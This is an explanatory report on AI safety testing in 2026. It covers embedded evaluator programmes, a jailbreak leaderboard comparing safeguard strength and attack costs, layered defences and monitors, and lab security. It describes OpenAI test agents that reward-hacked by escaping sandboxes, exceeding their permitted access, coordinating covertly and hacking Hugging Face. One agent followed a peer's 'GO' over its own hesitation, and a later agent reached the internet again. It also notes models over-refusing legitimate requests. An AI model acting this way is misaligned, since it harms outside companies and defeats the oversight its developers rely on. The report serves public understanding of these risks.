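Evaluators can also depend on developers for money. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would bring in evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, which it is paying at least $1 billion over five years, as Constantin reports. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic wrote that pooled or government funds should pay for evaluators, but that neither exists yet.

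In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and practitioners ask developers to choose evaluators that have no other significant business with them. Accenture would fail that condition. The signatories also ask that evaluators have full editorial control and disclose the terms of their access, which would fill some of the gaps in the table.

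### Could a short window be enough?

Developers can argue that a day of testing now accomplishes more than it used to. Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 4.6 included about 2,400 investigations, in which another AI model posed as the user and scored the answers. In a separate audit, the company ran twenty AI investigators at a time for about fifty rounds, using each round's findings to plan the next. No human team could do that much in a week. But outside testers gain less from automation if they share a capped connection, and even with automation, Apollo still had to design a new kind of experiment.

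Another argument for shorter testing is that successive models differ less than they once did. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5, and testers could reuse many of the same methods. This is a good reason to test a minor upgrade for less time, but nobody can tell whether an upgrade is minor without testing it. Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, up from 37.6% for Opus 4.5, while its score on a leading programming test hardly changed.

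Testing continues after launch. Anthropic shared a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risks with METR on February 11, six days after the model's release, and METR reviewed a version of it again in March. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but suspected that some misaligned behaviours remained undetected. Once a model is public, researchers can study it without asking for permission. Late testing is a reasonable backstop if a company keeps its weights private, because it can tighten its filters when someone finds a problem, but a poor one if it publishes them, because it can't recall the copies.

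### Testing during training

A longer testing window before launch doesn't help with harm that happens before launch. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares pre-deployment testing with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Those tests work because the main danger is to the customer. An AI model can cause harm before it has customers, if a thief copies its weights or if it exceeds its permitted access while the developer's staff are using it.

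The case for involving testers earlier became stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model couldn't have caught this, because the incident happened much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Testers who receive only the model can't examine those procedures.

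Apollo proposes placing evaluators inside the company throughout development instead. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that these assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It recommends that they cover how AI agents inside the company are monitored, what those agents can access, and whether the models are aligned. The first two are security subjects, and ordinary pre-release tests have largely missed them.

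On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first partners. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, covering training, evaluations and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

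*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have six weeks from early December, or about 30 working days. Its staff can study a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one used only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. It can't publish results about internal-only models, but the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings.

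These periods are much longer than most of the windows in the table, but the access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but thought the company appeared to be retreating from a stronger commitment.

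The restrictions on publishing matter most for the internal-only models that embedded testing is meant to reach. If Transluce finds a serious fault in one, OpenAI's oversight committee will know about it, but the public won't. Apollo said in December that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to determine in its four months whether the models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

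## How much harder does investment in safeguards make misuse?

Testing protects the public only if the developer can fix the weaknesses that testers find. When a weakness allows misuse, developers address it with safeguards in and around the model. In July 2026, testers could break the safeguards on two leading models for less than $300 each but failed to break those on two others with the same attacks.

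### How the layers work

The innermost safeguard is the model's own training. Developers reward the model for declining harmful requests, and some also train it to reason about their rules before it answers. This training requires no separate system when the model runs, but the same network must both help users and judge whether their requests are harmful. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for weaknesses. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he compares many of the most effective attacks to social engineering of "a rather credulous individual".

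Classifiers check the conversation separately from the main model. An input classifier checks each request and can block it before the main model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer and can cut it off. An attacker who gets the main model to comply still has to evade both classifiers. Classifiers work better if they check the whole conversation rather than one message at a time.

Other detectors use the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. A small classifier called a probe can learn which activation patterns accompany harmful answers. Probes add little computation because the model produces the activations anyway. They can also be harder to fool with disguised wording, because the model has to represent what a request means in order to fulfil it.

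Developers can also monitor the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Gleave would choose this layer if he could have only one, because even a jailbroken model usually reveals in its reasoning what it is about to do. That advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

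Account-level monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations. If OpenAI judges an account to be high-risk, Astra refuses a broader range of hacking requests from it. Banning accounts works less well, because resellers sell new ones cheaply. Gleave suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would raise the cost of losing an account without forcing customers to prove their identity.

The last layer is rapid repair. OpenAI has a team on call around the clock to investigate newly reported jailbreaks, and it tests new models against the jailbreaks that earlier testing uncovered. If someone reports a jailbreak and OpenAI repairs it, an attacker who relied on it may have to start again.

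Several layers of safeguards are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 0.1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if the same attacks get past all three. Gleave warns that probes can create this problem, because several defences may rely on the same activations.

### Four models and the same attacks

The fullest public comparison of these defences is FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

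The team paired these attacks with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Half the requests stated a harmful purpose openly. The other half asked for technical details with little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed them.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested attacks in three stages. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. The team ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 (75%). Automated graders judged whether each answer complied, addressed the request and contained enough specific harmful content. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the graders had marked 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful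 and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the counts below are probably too low.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

For Grok and Gemini, the average cost is the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. The search found none for Claude or GPT, so Timm and colleagues used a statistical rule instead. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 attacks of that kind would succeed. They then estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that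 rare. The resulting $14,200 depends heavily on the size of the test, and a larger test would have either raised the figure or found a jailbreak.

Timm and colleagues also made a second estimate, which is better for comparison because the $14,200 figure was calculated the same way. It assumes a thrifty attacker who tries each attack on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, confirms the rest on about a hundred requests and stops at the first universal jailbreak. It also adjusts for attacks that are minor variations of one another. For a typical domain, this attacker would spend $164 on Grok and $393 on Gemini. The strongest models therefore cost at least 87 times as much to break as Grok and 36 times as much as Gemini, compared with 245 and 51 times on the headline figures. Neither estimate includes the cost of the attacker's labour, and both assume access to FAR.AI's tools.

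FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result when it says $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok in every domain. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

FAR.AI published a minimal standard for safeguards alongside the results. To meet it, a model must resist known and easily discovered attacks of this kind, using defences that other developers already run. Grok and Gemini don't meet the standard. FAR.AI doesn't treat a pass as proof of security, partly because it left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses.

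Other testers have jailbroken models that FAR.AI could not. A universal jailbreak has since got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, also withstood FAR.AI's attacks, but the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke it within hours, according to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response*.

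SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, did not respond to a request for comment. Rohin Shah, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, replied that the results weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because jailbreaks differ in severity. His objection has some merit, since FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. One study found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 92%, but more recent research at Anthropic found that this loss nearly disappears in newer frontier models. Google therefore can't assume that jailbroken answers will be poor.

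### Does the gap reflect investment?

FAR.AI attributes the difference to effort, calling security "a choice, not a limit of technology" in its announcement. The best evidence for this comes from comparing domains within one model, where general capability is the same. Timm and colleagues recorded how often, with no jailbreak, each company's filters blocked the technical requests before the model answered. The costs in the table come from the estimate for a thrifty attacker.

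| Domain | Grok: blocked | Grok: cost | Gemini: blocked | Gemini: cost | GPT: blocked | Claude: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 81% | Over $14,200 | 97% | Over $14,200 | 81% | 100% |
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 3% | $307 | 3% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 3% | $136 | 0% | $393 | 20% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 | 6% | 100% |
| Hacking | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 | 81% | 100% |

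Grok and Gemini resisted the random attacks in biology, where their filters blocked most requests, but failed in every other domain. Both companies can evidently build stronger protection, but they applied it only to biology. A model's resistance didn't depend only on its filter, however. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks in chemistry although its filter blocked only 3% of requests, so its other layers must have stopped them. Grok's filter blocked 39% of chemical requests, yet Grok was cheapest to break in chemistry.

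Changes between versions also suggest targeted work. The red-teamer's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, while the numbers in other domains stayed about the same or rose. The weaker models did recognise danger. When Timm and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests, Grok 4.5 labelled as harmful or blocked 359 of 360, and the other three did so for all 360.

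None of this shows how much money would close the gap, because the companies don't publish what they spend on safeguards. The same effort may also provide less protection in some domains than in others. Gleave says biology has a relatively clear boundary between harmless and dangerous questions. In chemistry, international treaties list the weapons, and the sensitive knowledge about manufacturing overlaps with ordinary industrial knowledge. Malicious software can closely resemble legitimate software.

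Strong safeguards also take time to build, however much a developer spends. Anthropic deployed classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. Timm and colleagues credit the strength of both companies' safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and repair. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI itself helped OpenAI improve GPT-5's safeguards, so OpenAI's later models may have been unusually well prepared for FAR.AI's methods.

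A developer can also make its model harder to jailbreak by having it refuse more legitimate requests. This annoys customers but doesn't require a larger budget. FAR.AI's comparison contained no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have got a perfect result. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a model safety index that addresses this by combining scores for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type. The index gives refusals more weight because it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

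### Progress since 2025

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the older one in about ten minutes with an attack it already knew, and needed more than seven hours for the newer one. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models also released six months apart.

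Davies calls this a rough measure, and it applies only to certain kinds of request. On one model, his team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content. He credits the improvement mainly to targeted investment rather than to models getting smarter. Seven hours is still less than one working day, and the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

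Expert hours become a less useful measure once attackers can automate the work. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced what it believes was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's defence system for its models. An expert may need weeks to develop such a method, but a program can then repeat it with little further labour.

OpenAI has reported a large improvement in trained refusals. In the company's own test, which used a collection of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by about four-fifths. The test measured only the model's refusals, so classifiers might stop some of the remaining requests. Harm would not necessarily fall by four-fifths, because Astra is also much better at hacking.

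More recent outside tests show a smaller gap between Google and OpenAI than FAR.AI found, although the tests aren't comparable with FAR.AI's. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt has a 5.7% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November 2026. For biological weapons, the figures are 6.2% and 2.9%. Attackers can try again, so small differences add up. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried a chemical weapons request ten times would succeed at least once 44% of the time against Neon and 13% against Astra.

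The spread is wider across the industry. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports that attacks over several messages succeeded 8% to 88% of the time, depending on which of 15 closed models they targeted. Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits from showing that models need them, but its finding agrees with FAR.AI's.

Attackers can also switch to a less protected model, as Z.ai did after Fable's defences spoiled its attempt to copy that model. Models with published weights are an easy option, since FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break the safeguards on one.

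### What protection costs

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how a safeguard can come to use less computing and refuse fewer ordinary requests. Anthropic trains these filters on examples that an AI model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In early 2025, the company reported that the filters increased the computing needed to run its model by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, it described a successor with a refusal rate of 0.05%. The successor runs a light check on every conversation and sends only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computing. Anthropic reported that it used one-fortieth as much computing as a version that ran the full check on every exchange.

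At those refusal rates, a million ordinary conversations would include 3,800 interruptions for the 2025 system and 500 for its successor, though Anthropic measured the rates on different traffic. Most of the people interrupted would be innocent. If, for illustration, one conversation in 100,000 were a real attempt at misuse, a million conversations would contain ten. Even if the newer system caught all ten, 490 of its 500 refusals, or 98%, would affect people with legitimate questions.

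When filters improve, developers can spend less on them or use them to check more. Whenever customers use Astra with tools, OpenAI now monitors for signs that the model is exceeding its permitted access, at what it calls "significant compute cost". OpenAI also says Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, so stronger protection doesn't always mean more false refusals.

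A company that isn't confident in its filters can set them to block anything near a dangerous subject. Gleave asked Fable 5 how brewers ferment sake, and the system treated this as a biology question and passed it to a less capable Claude model. Few customers will leave over such an incident. Filtering hacking this broadly would cost developers much more, because writing malicious software resembles ordinary programming, and programming tools bring in much of their revenue.

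Security workers bear much of this burden, since they need to find the same flaws as attackers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate defensive work, and expected more disruption at launch than it ultimately intends. It first gave a small group of testers access to the model's advanced hacking abilities, with more defenders due to get access later under a programme called Daybreak Blue. The disruption can matter most in an emergency. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the investigators had to use a model with published weights because closed models refused to help with the analysis, according to Gleave.

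### How serious must a jailbreak be?

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether one jailbreak justified taking a model off the market. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Trusted organisations could use Mythos, a version of the same model without the public safeguards. Those safeguards were meant to stop people from using Fable to search for security flaws, but *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) reported that users had soon got round them.

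On June 12, the government barred anyone who wasn't a US citizen from using either model. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, the reported cause was a jailbreak, discovered by Amazon, that let Fable search for flaws.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was "narrow" and gave no more help with malicious work than other publicly available models do. Some security experts doubted that it was a failure at all. Katie Moussouris told The Atlantic that the behaviour was "the model working as intended" for defence (quoted in Willison, 2026). A programmer has to find a flaw before repairing it, so any model that is useful to defenders will also reveal some flaws to attackers.

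The comparison with other models is Anthropic's strongest argument that this jailbreak could add little harm, but it is a weaker argument that the safeguards work. Anthropic had released a more capable model on the understanding that its defences would hold, and a failure in a minor case may mean that a worse failure is possible. A narrow jailbreak may still be harmful, because an attacker with a single target may need only one kind of help.

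The government lifted its restrictions on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported exploit more than 99% of the time, but that figure doesn't cover other exploits. Anthropic also reportedly agreed to look for security risks in its models, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on future releases. FAR.AI tested Fable two weeks later, so its clean result applies only to the version with the new classifier. FAR.AI might have missed the problem in the original version anyway, because a jailbreak that works on only a few hacking requests can't meet its 75% threshold.

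Developers also disagree about how urgently to fix jailbreaks. Gleave says that one company treated a universal jailbreak as a top priority, while another told FAR.AI that fixing a similar one was "not on our roadmap". When Fable returned, Anthropic called for a shared industry framework for rating jailbreaks, and in September OpenAI said that it was working on a common rating system with industry partners. The dispute over Fable suggests that such a system would have to measure separately how many harmful requests a jailbreak unlocks, how much the answers add to what people can get elsewhere, and how much skill and money an attacker needs to use it.

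## What happened when security inside the laboratories fell behind?

Misuse filters protect a model once customers can use it, but they do little against theft or escape in the months before launch. The risk is in one respect higher inside the laboratory than outside, because developers test a model without some of its safeguards to learn how much harm it could do. As a result, the least restrained version of a frontier model is often available only to its developer.

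### Protecting the weights from thieves

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from the research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
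| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

To move up the scale, a developer has to keep every copy of the weights on a few closely watched machines, reduce the number of people who can reach them and prepare for disloyal staff. The top levels also require isolated networks and specially secured hardware. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues considered level 5 unattainable and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

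Google DeepMind built RAND's security levels into its safety framework. In 2025 it recommended level 2 for a model that could substantially help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic doesn't use RAND's levels. When it tightened security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. That standard is close to level 3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, objected that Anthropic had loosened the requirement about a week before announcing that it had met it.

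RAND's scale ranked attackers by their people and money. That measure becomes less reliable once AI agents can do the work of skilled staff, because a small group may then manage an operation that used to take ten professionals. The scale also assumes that the attacker is a person. A model under test already runs on the developer's machines, so it is more like an insider than an outside attacker. OpenAI learned what a model in that position could do in July 2026.

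### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents must find and exploit flaws in software. It wanted to measure the full hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release, so it left off the safeguards that protect its public products. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they escaped by using flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and Hugging Face's systems.

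Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, but they had inferred that it might store the answers to the test. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution". The attack was an example of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developer didn't intend.

The design of the test made this more likely. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some may have no known solution. OpenAI had meant most of the agents to work alone, but they found a way to leave notes on an internal server and used it as a message board to share discoveries and divide up the work. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they had read about the test online, wrongly concluded that OpenAI's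 grading required more, and kept attacking Hugging Face for days without raising their scores.

Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, then continued when a fellow agent posted "GO". It treated that message as permission, as an agent does when a prompt injection succeeds.

Hugging Face had meanwhile detected the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an autonomous agent system that moved through several internal clusters over a weekend and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or the software it distributes. Its staff used their own AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged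 events, which took hours instead of days.

In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI added that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle datasets for its users, and had downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face wrote its account from its own logs before it knew that OpenAI was involved, so the fact that the two accounts agree on the main events is good evidence that they happened as described. The explanation of why the models behaved as they did rests mostly on OpenAI's records, although METR and Redwood Research also investigated and published their own report.

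### The warnings before July

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw one of them using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop it.

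On July 4, the agents crashed the internal server they were using. Security staff revoked credentials, blocked the route they knew about and allowed hacking tests to resume on July 7. Agents were back on the internet a day later. They compromised Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI noticed nothing until another alarm on July 19. It connected the two events the next day. The leaders who dealt with the crash hadn't understood how important the message board was, although colleagues had seen it in use six weeks before.

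The monitoring tool worked, but people misjudged its alarm, so a larger security budget wouldn't necessarily have changed the decision on June 27. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. Such rules are easy to write, but following them can mean stopping an important run.

OpenAI also hadn't extended its monitors that read a model's written reasoning to these tests, though it already used them on many large training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. The company had a reason to remove the model's refusals, because refusals would hide how well the model could hack. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches, because monitoring doesn't change the score.

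OpenAI later estimated that its August monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The company made both estimates after it knew what to look for, so the safeguards might have performed worse in July. Even so, the estimates suggest that OpenAI didn't need to invent much. It had protected some of its most dangerous experiments less well than its products.

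OpenAI's first search of its records also missed many incidents. On July 28, the company reported a small number of other cases in which its models had used exposed credentials on outside services. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by late September the company had acknowledged dozens more incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. In some of them, agents had leaked ChatGPT users' private images. All the activity OpenAI had reported by then dated from July 20 or earlier, so the count rose because the search continued, not because the problem was getting worse.

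Anthropic reported similar trouble, saying that Claude had hacked three companies, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, which asked whether this was a real worry or marketing. The UK AI Security Institute found 19 instances in which Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted attacks. These disclosures make it hard to blame the incidents on one badly built sandbox, but they can't be used to rank the companies, because OpenAI's count rose when it searched harder and a developer with poor logs would have few incidents to report.

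### Astra and the first pause

OpenAI then moved effort from capability to security, on dates that outsiders can follow.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Stops frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using internet tools, then reviews each type of work before it resumes |
| Late July to August | Pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
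| August 7 | Warns that Astra may have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity |
| August 28 | Restarts the large reinforcement learning run that it had held back |
| September 1 | Designates Astra as Critical |
| September 3 | Releases Astra |
| September 20 to October 1 | Pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models after a second escape |

Astra, which had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, was a separate reason for caution. OpenAI's policy requires protection during development once a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI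 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

Further tests confirmed the suspicion. Experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating system that their makers had hardened. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. In a test on 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities, it also used two zero-days that the testers hadn't known about. OpenAI had never placed a model at this level before.

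The threshold worked as its designers intended. OpenAI delayed Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That caution matters because tests tend to underestimate what a model can do. But Astra went on sale only 27 days after the warning, once OpenAI had decided that its safeguards, including better resistance to jailbreaks, sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI made that judgement itself. Under its framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

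The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold. During the pause, OpenAI tried to break into its own research environments and fixed the weaknesses it found. It also redirected staff to security, safety and alignment, which Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) described as moving resources towards safety. OpenAI did not say how many people moved or for how long.

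### The second escape

On September 20, an agent in a training run reached the internet again. It was practising searches and should have seen only an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then suspended all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

Before the run, OpenAI had drawn up a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The argument "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", the company wrote in a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It also assumed that monitors would detect any successful attempt to do so. Because these assumptions were written down, OpenAI knew which other work relied on the first one when it failed. But a safety case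 can't be stronger than the testing behind its assumptions, and OpenAI's attack tests had missed this gap.

Kahn took the escape as a sign that the August improvements were insufficient, and they clearly were in the sense that a model again got out of a sandbox. But the damage was far smaller than in July, when hundreds of agents took part in an attack on another company. In September, OpenAI reported that one agent had consulted a chatbot. That comparison may be too favorable to OpenAI, because Transluce said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not responded to Kahn's questions about this when he published.

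During the second pause, OpenAI also postponed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

Persistence is valuable in an agent that must work for hours without help. It was also one of the four patterns that OpenAI blamed for the July attack, in which agents facing impossible tasks tried increasingly risky methods instead of giving up. Developers therefore face a trade-off between capability and security in how a model behaves, as well as in how they divide chips and staff. OpenAI's remedy is to train models, using rewards, to recognise a broken task and either ask for clarification or stop. If this training works,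 a model could persist with difficult tasks and still abandon impossible ones, provided it can tell which are which.

### What the extra security cost

The clearest figure is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. If a job runs a model on 1,000 processors, monitoring needs about 200 more.

A developer with only 1,000 processors would have to use about 167 of them for monitoring, leaving 833 to run the model. The job would then take a fifth longer, or 36 days instead of 30. Monitoring may add proportionally less computing in reinforcement learning, because part of the job's computing goes to updating the weights and not to producing the outputs that monitors read. If 600 of the 1,000 processors produce outputs, monitoring would need 120 more processors, an increase of 12%.

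Small detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing and look at the whole sequence of actions. The overhead is lower than it would be if the investigators had to read everything, because they never see what the detectors let through.

The delay is harder to measure. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in all. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 73 days after its predecessor, so at that pace 25 days is about a third of the time between models. OpenAI didn't lose all of that time, because some work continued during the first pause. But the disruption outlasted that pause. OpenAI restarted its large run more than five weeks after discovering the attack, and in mid-August staff still had to move a significant number of Astra jobs to more secure environments.

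Some of the jobs in that queue were safety research, which needs access to the same models. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which limited the harm to its own defences, but a halt to model use can still slow safety research.

Computing power was already short. By September 11, demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT tier, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Siddiqui didn't attribute the freeze to monitoring, but OpenAI was also monitoring Astra whenever customers used it with tools, and processors assigned to that work couldn't serve new subscribers.

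After the July incident, Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists because of a test from which it gained nothing. OpenAI bears the cost of a pause itself, but much of the damage from an escape falls on other companies. The economic models of security spending predict that companies will spend too little on protection in that situation.

### Anthropic's decision not to pause

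Anthropic didn't follow OpenAI. It argued that its safeguards prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. It supported this with a 186-page risk report and said it didn't need to halt work on its most capable models as long as those safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

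The argument is sound if the condition is true, because a pause gives a developer time to repair its defences, and one whose defences already work would gain nothing from it. But it is hard to know whether defences work. OpenAI had also tested and validated its sandbox before July. Anthropic's admission that Claude had hacked three companies also gives reason to doubt its confidence, even if it has since fixed the weaknesses involved. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons both to sound responsible and to keep releasing models.

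Others thought OpenAI had done too little. Axios observed that neither company was stopping and that the industry had settled on the milder word "pacing". Siddiqui's headline compared OpenAI's assurances to a child's promise. Within days of the first disclosure, AI executives were also demanding a fuller explanation, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions while the investigation continued. Until the full report came five weeks later, other developers with similar sandboxes had only partial information about how theirs might fail.

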